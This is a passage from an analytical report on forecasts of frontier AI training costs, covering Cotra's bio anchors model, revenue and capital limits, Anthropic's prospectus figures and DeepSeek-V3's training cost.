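| Algorithmic efficiency triples every year | late 2031 |

A tenfold change in the starting sum moves the date by about 2.8 years in either direction. Cotra's actual error for 2025, a factor of 2 to 2.5, moves it by about a year.

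For a system with a much higher requirement, the spending ceiling matters more than the starting sum. Suppose the original assumptions, under which the largest run reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP in 2047, make transformative AI affordable in 2050. If spending starts at $10 billion, it reaches the ceiling in 2038, but the 2050 date does not change because a developer can still spend only 1% of GDP that year. Starting at $100 million delays the date by two years, to 2052.

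Growth rates have a bigger effect because their errors compound. John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with newer data from Epoch AI and found effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, whereas *Takeoff speeds update* gives 2.5-fold for the original. The new data and estimates of how much research AI could already automate moved the forecast for automating the whole economy from around 2040 to around 2030. The Astral Codex Ten essay attributes most of the original error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra and Davidson had put at about 30% a year but which was about 200% in the data.

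### Objections to the spending assumption

The most detailed challenge came from the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, who answered similar questions to Cotra's, though not in direct response to her. Their median forecast of $35 million for the largest training run of 2024, combined with their forecast for 2050, implies that spending doubles every 8.4 years. Hadshar put their answers on spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model. The chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the overall median date moved from 2050 to around 2090. The slower growth in spending made more difference than any other input.

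Cotra had asked what companies could afford, while many of the superforecasters had multiplied current costs by a modest factor. They argued that technology companies were cutting costs, that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth of models, and that a run should not last more than a few months, which limits its cost. The first two arguments soon proved wrong as spending rose sharply.

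One team's argument has held up better. It expected AI systems to become modular after 2024, so that single experiments could stay small while total spending on training rose a great deal. The two did diverge, but because developers spread their money over experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Cotra's single spending path could not represent the team's distinction between spending on one experiment and total spending.

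In her 2022 update, Cotra partly addressed the criticism by rating a billion-dollar run by 2025 as slightly less likely, but she did not lower her estimates as far as the superforecasters did. She reviewed Hadshar's comparison and confirmed that it was reasonable to read her 2.5-year figure as the doubling time from 2025 onwards.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts another criticism, from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. He argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for chip prices and algorithmic efficiency instead of ranges. Its treatment of spending on the largest run had the same weakness. Cotra had given conservative alternatives and published a spreadsheet in which readers could try other values. But changing one number at a time reveals little about how likely several errors are to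 occur together, or to cancel out as they did in her estimate of the largest run of 2025.

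## Predictions that capital or revenue would limit training spending

Cotra assumed that a company would eventually pay up to 1% of a country's output for a single run. Other forecasters expected a lack of funds to limit spending before it reached that level. Some extended a cost trend until the cost exceeded the size of the economy, and others compared companies' spending on AI with their revenue from it.

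### Costs that outgrow the economy

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez, then at OpenAI, reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. They expected cost to end this growth eventually but thought it could last several more years, because the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars and the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

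Ryan Carey replied that summer in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, published by the research project AI Impacts. The compute used in the largest runs was growing far faster than chips were getting cheaper, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, it would rise from $10 million to $1 billion in less than three years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, depending on how much of the economy was devoted to it.

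The trend ended much sooner. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, the largest run on OpenAI's 2018 chart, dates from October 2017. GPT-3 followed 31 months later and used about twice as much computation, while the trend implied more than 500 times as much. GPT-3 cost around $5 million, so a shortage of money can't have ended the trend.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the exercise in 2022 in a paper also called *AI and Compute*. They found that if the 3.4-month doubling resumed, the largest run would cost more than the annual output of the United States by about 2026. A cost that starts at GPT-3's $4.6 million in May 2020 and doubles every 3.4 months does pass $30 trillion in late 2026. They concluded that growth had to slow because of cost, chip supply and the difficulty of running so many chips together,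 and that progress would have to come more from better algorithms.

The cost of the most expensive training run grew about 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Lohn and Musser were right that the old trend could not continue, though it had already ended when they wrote. Their forecast about algorithms was more useful, and Anthropic's small training runs in 2026 fit it well.

Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, extrapolated from the slower growth of later years. In *This can't go on(?)* (2023), he calculated that the hardware for a single run would cost more than annual US GDP by the mid-2030s. As a rough check, if the price of a cluster started at GPT-4's $800 million in March 2023 and grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach $40 trillion in mid-2035, which matches his result.

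Heim gave this as a reason to expect a slowdown, but growth in hardware costs has not slowed so far. Colossus 2, at $47 billion, costs more than twice what a trend like his implies for late 2026. However, no known training run has used the whole site, so hardware costs can keep rising for years while the cost of the largest run stays flat.

### Too little revenue for the spending

By 2024 the doubts were about the next few years rather than the distant future. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published *AI's $600B Question* that June. He doubled the $150 billion a year that Nvidia was about to earn from data-centre chips, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled the result because the companies that buy the computing need a profit margin. AI would therefore have to bring in $600 billion a year to justify the spending, and even on generous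 assumptions Cahn could find only about $100 billion.

Goldman Sachs published similar doubts the same month in *Gen AI*. Jim Covello, the bank's head of stock research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He thought investors might lose enthusiasm if important uses did not become apparent within 12 to 18 months (by the end of 2025).

In September 2025 Fortune (2025) quoted an investor who calculated that AI companies needed $480 billion of revenue to earn their target return, compared with about $20 billion at the time. Later that month Deutsche Bank argued that the boom could last only if technology spending stayed "parabolic", which it called highly unlikely (Edwards, 2025). Edwards also reported an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI revenue in 2030 would be $800 billion less than the amount needed to pay for the computing.

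Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, by contrast, projected training clusters costing more than $100 billion by 2030 and argued that AI companies' revenue would justify them if it kept growing at its current rate. The two sides mostly agreed about the sums but disagreed about whether revenue that had grown severalfold a year from a tiny base would continue to do so.

Cahn's gap has since widened. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which would require $2 trillion of revenue by the last step of his calculation. Deutsche Bank expects AI revenue outside China to exceed $200 billion this year, up from less than $1 billion in 2022. The required revenue was six times actual revenue in 2024 and is roughly ten times now, yet spending has more than doubled. His calculation compares one year's investment with one year's revenue, but investors can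 wait several years for their return. It measures how much future growth they are counting on and doesn't predict when they will stop investing.

### Amodei on bankruptcy

Amodei argued in 2026 that because a data centre takes one to two years to build, a company has to order its computing for 2027 before it knows what it will sell that year. If it buys enough computing to match an expected $1 trillion of revenue but earns only $800 billion, no hedge can save it from bankruptcy. A one-year delay in tenfold growth would be enough to cause such a shortfall. Brave New Coin's *Anthropic AI CEO Dario Amodei Warns $1 Trillion Compute Era Could Push* reports these remarks. It also reports him as saying that training already costs billions of dollars per system, which is hard to reconcile with the size of Anthropic's own models unless he meant research budgets.

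This limit differs from Cahn's because a company with fast-growing revenue and excellent prospects can still fail if it buys one year too early. A cautious company will therefore order less than its own forecast implies, and the faster it expects to grow, the larger the difference.

Anthropic's sales show how narrow the margin for error is. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to $4.6 billion. If revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, an elevenfold increase. But third-quarter growth was 45%, which is equivalent to 4.4-fold a year. At that pace, Anthropic's annualized revenue would reach about $430 billion by the end of 2027. A company with that much revenue would still go bankrupt if it had ordered $1 trillion of computing.

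### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion

The largest sum in this group comes from an October 2026 Deutsche Bank report on superintelligence. The bank assumed that training a human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 3. According to 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), a Chinese news summary, finishing in four months would take 7.8 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 26 gigawatts of power, and the hardware would cost about $900 billion.

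The price, about $35 billion per gigawatt, is in line with that of current sites. The speed is more optimistic, because each chip would have to sustain 1.2 × 10^16 operations a second. That is about 30 times the speed of an H100 at 40% utilisation in the 16-bit format, so the bank must be assuming much lower numerical precision. If each gigawatt cost as much per year as the one-gigawatt site described earlier, using 26 gigawatts for four months would cost about $74 billion.

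Deutsche Bank does not expect anyone to pay that. It estimates that if chips keep improving and getting cheaper, the hardware will cost about $200 billion by 2030 and the run about $20 billion. Amodei and Cotra also forecast the cost of a run, and the bank's figure is five times what Cotra's path gives for that year. The bank lists grid connections, equipment deliveries and financing as the obstacles, with waits of up to three years for some transformers. It also lists early signs that AI is splitting companies into adopters and losers, including a continuing shortage of computing power. 张 reports in *生存还是毁灭？* that the price of renting chips for a year has risen by about a third in the past year.

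### The limits scored

| Forecast | Predicted limit | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | None for several more years | Missed; the trend broke by 2020 |
| Carey, 2018 | Trend ends between 2022 and 2028 at the latest | Met, but not for want of money |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Trend breaks before a run costs as much as US output, about 2026 | Met; it had already broken |
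| Heim, 2023 | Hardware for one run exceeds US output in the mid-2030s | Still open |
| Cahn, June 2024 | $600 billion of yearly revenue needed | No date; the gap has widened |
| Covello, June 2024 | Investors may lose enthusiasm by the end of 2025 | Did not happen |
| Deutsche Bank, September 2025 | Spending will not stay "parabolic" | Missed so far |
| Bain, September 2025 | Revenue $800 billion short in 2030 | Still open |
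| Amodei, 2026 | Bankruptcy for a company whose revenue comes late | Still open |
| Deutsche Bank, October 2026 | $200 billion of hardware and a $20 billion run by 2030 | Still open |

Covello's warning depended on a condition that did not hold, because programmers and businesses began paying for AI that writes code. Deutsche Bank's 2025 forecast was far off, since the four largest American spenders plan to raise capital investment by up to 79% in 2026.

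Published estimates show no rise in the record for a single training run since July 2025, as the sceptics of 2024 and 2025 would have expected. They thought a shortage of money would be the cause, but money kept coming in and companies spent it on other things.

### From revenue to the largest run

All these arguments concern a company's total budget. Four factors connect it to a single run:

cost of largest run = (revenue + new capital) × share spent on compute × share of compute for research × share of research compute in one run

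Anthropic is the best example because it has published its accounts. In the first half of 2026 it had $16.3 billion of revenue and raised $110.8 billion from investors and lenders. It spent 7% of the combined total, or $8.945 billion, on computing. That is a rate of about $18 billion a year. If 60% of that goes to research and 10% of the research compute goes into one run, the largest run costs about $1.1 billion. On the same assumptions, a $10 billion run requires $167 billion of computing a year.

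The 60% can be replaced with a better figure. Less than a third of the first-half computing served customers and most of it went to research, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the computing bill. That leaves at most 73% for research. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the computing cost of research and development. This is more than the whole computing bill, so it probably includes salaries and other expenses.)

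Anthropic has not published the share of its research compute spending that goes to a single final training run. For GPT-4.5, the central cost estimate equals 7.8% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. MiniMax's share was 22.6% for all its final runs together, which makes that figure a generous upper limit for a single run. At the low end, Nesov's working figure for Fable 5, about $420 million on rented H100s, would be 3.2% of Anthropic's research compute spending at the first-half rate.

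| Yearly compute spending | Research share | Share in one run | Largest run | Yearly compute for a $10 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17.9 billion | 60% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) | $1.1 billion | $167 billion |
| $17.9 billion | 73% | 7.8% (GPT-4.5) | $1.0 billion | $176 billion |
| $17.9 billion | 73% | 22.6% (MiniMax) | $3.0 billion | $61 billion |
| $17.9 billion | 73% | 3.2% (guess for Fable 5) | $420 million | $430 billion |
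| $39.6 billion | 73% | 7.8% (GPT-4.5) | $2.3 billion | $176 billion |

The last row uses You's calculation that Anthropic's spending reached a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could therefore afford a run of more than $2 billion if it divided its budget as OpenAI did in 2024. The two assumed shares are reasonable as a pair because the higher research share and the lower share for one run nearly cancel out. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the last factor, which changes the answer sevenfold.

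If Anthropic's compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach $167 billion a year in autumn 2027 and $430 billion in spring 2028. At those levels, a $10 billion run would take up an ordinary share of its budget. Anthropic could already fund one by committing an unusually large share, since $10 billion is about a third of what it would spend on research compute in a year at the third-quarter rate. Money is no longer the obstacle it was in 2024, when a run of that size would have cost several times the company's entire computing bill.

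### What Anthropic earns and holds

Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post on the prospectus. In that quarter, the company had $11.6 billion of revenue and an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters shown. EconoTimes reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from a non-cash revaluation of notes that convert into shares.

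The improvement then stalled. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that revenue rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, but computing costs rose faster, reaching 58% of revenue.

Anthropic also has a large reserve. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion, though Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives $122 billion. Tully expects the share sale to add another $100 billion. The figures may change, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a preliminary prospectus with no share price.

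Investors are counting on much more revenue than this. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030, with a gross margin of 40–50%. If Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, it would spend $166–216 billion a year. With the assumed shares of 60% and 10%, the largest run would cost $10–13 billion. The revenue that Anthropic's shareholders were already counting on by June 2026 would therefore be enough for a $10 billion run, though at a later date than its chief executive gave.

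### Why the counts of commitments differ

Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing than it now uses, and journalists who read the same prospectus disagree about the total cost. Forlini (2026) counts $542–567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Tully gives $630 billion, Kahn up to $750 billion, and Parekh and Mowshowitz about $800 billion.

Most of the gap comes from two items. The first is Anthropic's five-year leases of Google's TPU chips through the chip company Broadcom. Parekh counts $161 billion for them, while Forlini mentions lease payments of $125.2 billion, excluding interest, but leaves them out of the total. Both figures probably cover the same contracts, since interest of about 9% a year would explain the difference. The second item is capacity worth $125–150 billion that starts between 2028 and 2031. Forlini treats it as agreed, whereas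 Parekh had listed up to $150 billion as still in negotiation in an earlier draft.

With Kahn's figure of $475 billion for cloud contracts, these pieces come close to every published total:

| Count | Cloud contracts | Chip leases | Later capacity | Sum | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forlini | $417 billion | left out | $125–150 billion | $542–567 billion | $542–567 billion |
| Tully | $475 billion | $161 billion | left out | $636 billion | $630 billion |
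| Kahn | $475 billion | $125 billion | $150 billion | $750 billion | up to $750 billion |
| Parekh, Mowshowitz | $475 billion | $161 billion | $150 billion | $786 billion | about $800 billion |

Only Forlini states the sum explicitly, so the other rows are a reconstruction. The $58 billion difference between the two figures for cloud contracts remains unexplained.

These totals cover spending over multiple years. The contracts in Forlini's $417 billion run for one to 20 years. If Anthropic spent $800 billion evenly over five years, it would buy $160 billion of computing a year, almost exactly what a $10 billion run requires under the assumed shares. Spread over ten years, the same commitments would support a run of about $5 billion.

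The commitments also expose Anthropic to the danger Amodei described. Tully counts 70% of the $630 billion as non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes about $441 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity. Its customers mostly pay by use, and Kahn notes that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The cash reserve covers less than a third of that $441 billion.

### OpenAI and the cloud companies

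OpenAI depends more on new capital than Anthropic does. In 2025 it had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about as much as its annualised revenue at the end of November. Investors have to fund everything else, including salaries, so if they lost confidence, OpenAI's budget would shrink much faster than Anthropic's.

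Google and Meta can pay for training out of their advertising profits, but their spending on data centres now exceeds those profits. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that both Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow because their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. According to Deutsche Bank, as reported by 新浪网, the big cloud companies are filling such gaps with debt.

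Lenders and shareholders can therefore slow construction even at very profitable companies. Some are already nervous. Shares in the computing suppliers CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell more than 30% in October 2026 as investors compared spending on AI with revenue, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes. A slowdown would affect training budgets after a delay, because the sites now under construction will still open.

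### Running into the supply of chips

The supply of chips limits how many a company can buy, however much money it has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that this limit is a few years away. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world's total was tripling.

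A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's only if its share of the total rises. If the two companies start with a combined 20% and that share grows by a third each year, it reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Google, Meta and xAI want more chips too, so this faster growth will probably end sooner.

After that, the leading developers can increase their computing power only as fast as the industry does. For them to keep quadrupling it, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even allowing for better chips. Spending is already close to 1% of world output. Epoch AI considers such growth from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 feasible only if AI begins to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Epoch AI does not predict that growth in computing power will stop suddenly, because constant spending would still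 add chips every year and the chips would keep improving.

This argument is stronger than Cahn's because it does not depend on investors' patience, though it assumes that recent growth rates continue until the limit. It applies to a developer's total computing power, and the largest run could keep growing after that total slowed. A developer whose budget had stopped growing could still make its largest run five times more expensive by raising that run's share of research compute from 8% to 40%, leaving less compute for experiments.

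## DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million figure

Most arguments about capital and revenue are based on the assumption that a leading model needs an expensive training run. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the best American models on many tests, and said that training it cost less than $6 million. A month later investors concluded from this that AI companies were overspending, and journalists have since cited DeepSeek's costs as evidence against the forecast of a $100 billion model.

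### What the sum covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but has slower connections to other chips, because Nvidia designed it to comply with American export rules. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company calculated the $5.6 million figure by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
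|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million figure is what the final training run would have cost at rental prices. DeepSeek did not rent the servers, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out. DeepSeek said the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see how much it matters.) The figure also excludes the cost of an early model in DeepSeek's R1 series, whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate during post-training.

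The figure is believable for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. On H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, that would cost $4.6 million, slightly less than DeepSeek's figure for pretraining. DeepSeek therefore paid an ordinary price per operation, and V3 was cheap because it needed few operations. DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can check the number of parameters. Outsiders cannot verify the number of tokens, but even with twice as many, pretraining would have cost only about $11 million.

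### Why the run needed so little computing

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about one in eighteen of them on each token. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, in which most layers contain many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight highest-scoring ones, in addition to any experts that process every token. If V3 had used all its parameters on every token, pretraining would have cost about $97 million at the same price per operation. That model would probably have been better than V3, so the saving compared with an equally capable model is less than eighteenfold.

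The experts sit on different chips, so if the router favours a few experts, the chips holding the others have to wait. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bonus to the router's score for each expert. After every training step, the software lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

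Tokens also have to travel between chips to reach their experts, and the H800's slower connections made this slow. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets a chip compute on one batch of text while it exchanges data for another. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

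DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format. Eight bits cover a narrow range of values, so software has to scale the numbers to fit, and one extreme value can reduce the precision of the others scaled with it. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so an outlier affected only its own group, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training.

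The GPU-hours and FLOP imply that V3's chips averaged about 35% of their 16-bit peak speed during pretraining. Denain and Wu treat that as the upper end of the normal range for an H800. The engineering therefore made the restricted H800 perform nearly as well as an H100 usually does, but most of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design.

Neither mixture-of-experts models nor 8-bit training was new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture-of-experts language models back to GShard, a Google translation model from 2020. SemiAnalysis wrote that leading American companies had used 8-bit training for some time.

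### The market's reaction

V3 attracted little public attention until late January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on it. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. *DeepSeek Could Have 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Law, 2025) put the loss in market value at more than $600 billion.

V3's $6 million was the rental cost of one run, but people compared it with the billions that American companies were spending in total. Some concluded that DeepSeek's methods were so efficient that the industry needed no more computing and had already built too much.

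In SemiAnalysis's reply, *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) likened citing the figure to quoting the price of one component as the price of a whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million.

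The $1.6 billion is not the cost of V3 either, because High-Flyer also used the chips for trading, and DeepSeek used them for research and for serving customers. V3 was trained on 2,048 chips, about 4% of the total, and a cluster of 2,048 would have cost about $100 million at the prices Aschenbrenner assumed for H100s. The development cost is harder to estimate, but if the final run used 10–23% of V3's research compute, the range Denain and Wu found at three other companies, the total research compute cost $25–58 million, excluding salaries.

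### Amodei's reply

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure but disputed the comparison with American companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions, and Anthropic had trained it nine to twelve months before V3. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by enough to halve the expected cost again, so a cost one eighth of Sonnet's would have been "totally normal".

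If "a few tens of millions" means $20–50 million, an eighth of that is $2.5–6.3 million, and V3's $5.6 million is near the top of the range. Without Amodei's allowance for V3's lower quality, the expected cost is $5–17 million, and V3 is near the bottom. His conclusion depends on the fourfold rate, which was a guess, but not on his judgement that his own company's model was better, since V3 fits the trend either way. He also had a political reason to play down V3, because he was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China and some people thought V3 showed the controls were useless.

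Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a more direct comparison. V3 ranked above all other open models in DeepSeek's tests, and both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. Llama used all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, eleven times as many as V3 used, and this accounts for nearly all of the difference in cost.

| Model | Released | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | not published | a few tens of millions of dollars |
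| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 27 million (estimate) | $54 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |

The cost estimates for Llama and gpt-oss assume $2 per chip-hour, the same rate as for V3. The chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. By these figures, V3 cost a tenth to a quarter as much as American models of similar ability from six months earlier. Within eight months of V3, OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b, a capable model, for less.

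### The $294,000 figure for R1

DeepSeek gave a cost for R1's training in September 2025, when Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero (a precursor that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone), 5,000 for preparing example answers and 41,000 for training R1 itself. At $2 an hour, the total is $294,000, excluding preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

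CTV News reported that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1, much less than the figures reported for American rivals. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* wrote that DeepSeek's paper had "completely shot down" Amodei's projection of $100 billion models, though Amodei had been forecasting the cost of the most expensive models. The $294,000 also covered only the training that turned V3 into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that the base model had cost about $6 million more. Using the $5.6 million figure for V3, the total was about $5.9 million.

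The disclosure helped settle an earlier disagreement. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek left the amount of computing used for R1 out of the original paper because outsiders could use it to work out how many chips the company had. Amodei had thought that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". If DeepSeek's count is complete, Amodei was right, since R1 added only 5% to V3's chip-hours.

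DeepSeek may also have saved money by distillation, which means training on the answers of a stronger model, but this is disputed. Patel and colleagues believed that some of its data came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that V3's training text, which came from the web, would have included some AI-generated material. To the extent that a company relies on distillation, its low costs depend on another company having paid to train the stronger model.

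### Chinese models since V3

The next widely quoted figure was $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The figure came from an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said the number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

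DeepSeek's next generation was larger. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the bigger of its two new models uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times V3's total. At V3's price per operation, pretraining would have cost about $16 million. DeepSeek also made post-training more elaborate by training separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then training a single model to imitate them all. The company estimated that the resulting model was three to six months behind the best models in reasoning.

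Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came closer to the leading American models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot says its architecture makes training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. Analysts at Bank of America, quoted by Tom's Hardware, gave part of the credit to large-scale pretraining. Moonshot does not appear to have published a training cost. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier in the year that the company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune (2026). But Forkast reported that Moonshot raised $3.9 billion between late 2025 and May 2026.

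K3 is not especially cheap to use. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4. The Decoder cites tests in which K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, not far below the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These prices suggest that Chinese developers' price advantage shrinks as their models approach the frontier, though they don't show how much the training cost.

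### The cheapest run and the most expensive one

American companies did not cut their budgets after January 2025. The four largest spenders raised their capital investment sharply that year and planned another large increase for 2026. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

V3's low cost could not directly refute a forecast about the most expensive run, because a cheap model does not lower the record cost. When DeepSeek published its figure, OpenAI had probably already spent about 70 times as much training GPT-4.5. Seven months later xAI released Grok 4, whose estimated cost was 88 times V3's. V3 would have counted against the forecasts only if cheaper methods had led the biggest spenders to do smaller runs.

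Amodei expected the opposite. He argued that a better model is so valuable that companies spend any savings on making the next one smarter, and that American developers would soon use DeepSeek's methods in "multi-billion dollar models". He was right that total spending would keep rising, but no known run has cost anywhere near that much. He also predicted that several American companies would have millions of chips in 2026 or 2027. That capacity forecast is close to coming true, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had the equivalent of at least a million H100s by the end of 2025.

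The idea that developers don't need enormous training runs has therefore held up better than the idea that they don't need enormous budgets. V3 is probably not the main reason Grok 4 still holds the published record, because developers had begun to shift from bigger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning about three months before V3's release.

DeepSeek's figures are more useful for forecasting the cost of following the leaders. A company with skilled engineers could come close to the best American models of mid-2024 with a $5.6 million run at the end of that year, and DeepSeek's 2026 model needed about $16 million of pretraining to stay three to six months behind the leaders. A newcomer would also have to pay for the research that made those runs possible, or learn enough from other companies' published work to avoid repeating it.

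## Whether the dollar cost of a single run is still worth forecasting

Total spending on AI computing has kept up with the bold forecasts of 2024, but spending on the largest single runs has not. Grok 4 still has the highest published cost, $490 million, although the richest developers could now afford a run many times as expensive.

### Why the money did not go into one run

One cause was the shift to reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated its effect by comparing models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. A lower loss means better pretraining. The figures below come from 机器之心. Each company measured loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

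| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost level after pretraining, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

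The comparison doesn't show what the reinforcement learning cost. It took little compute at first, with DeepSeek's R1 adding only 5% to the chip-hours of V3. But by autumn 2025, Transformer reported that effective post-training was becoming comparable in cost to pretraining. Post-training counts towards the cost of a final run, so this explanation works better for 2025 than for 2026.

OpenAI also needed its chips for experiments and for serving customers. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that tying up half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed more than half, about 320,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilisation. One estimate put customers' share of OpenAI's computing at 44%, which would have left only 280,000 chips for everything else. Sholto Douglas,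 a researcher at Anthropic, said a company should put experiments first because it wants to be sure its methods work before it commits to an expensive run.

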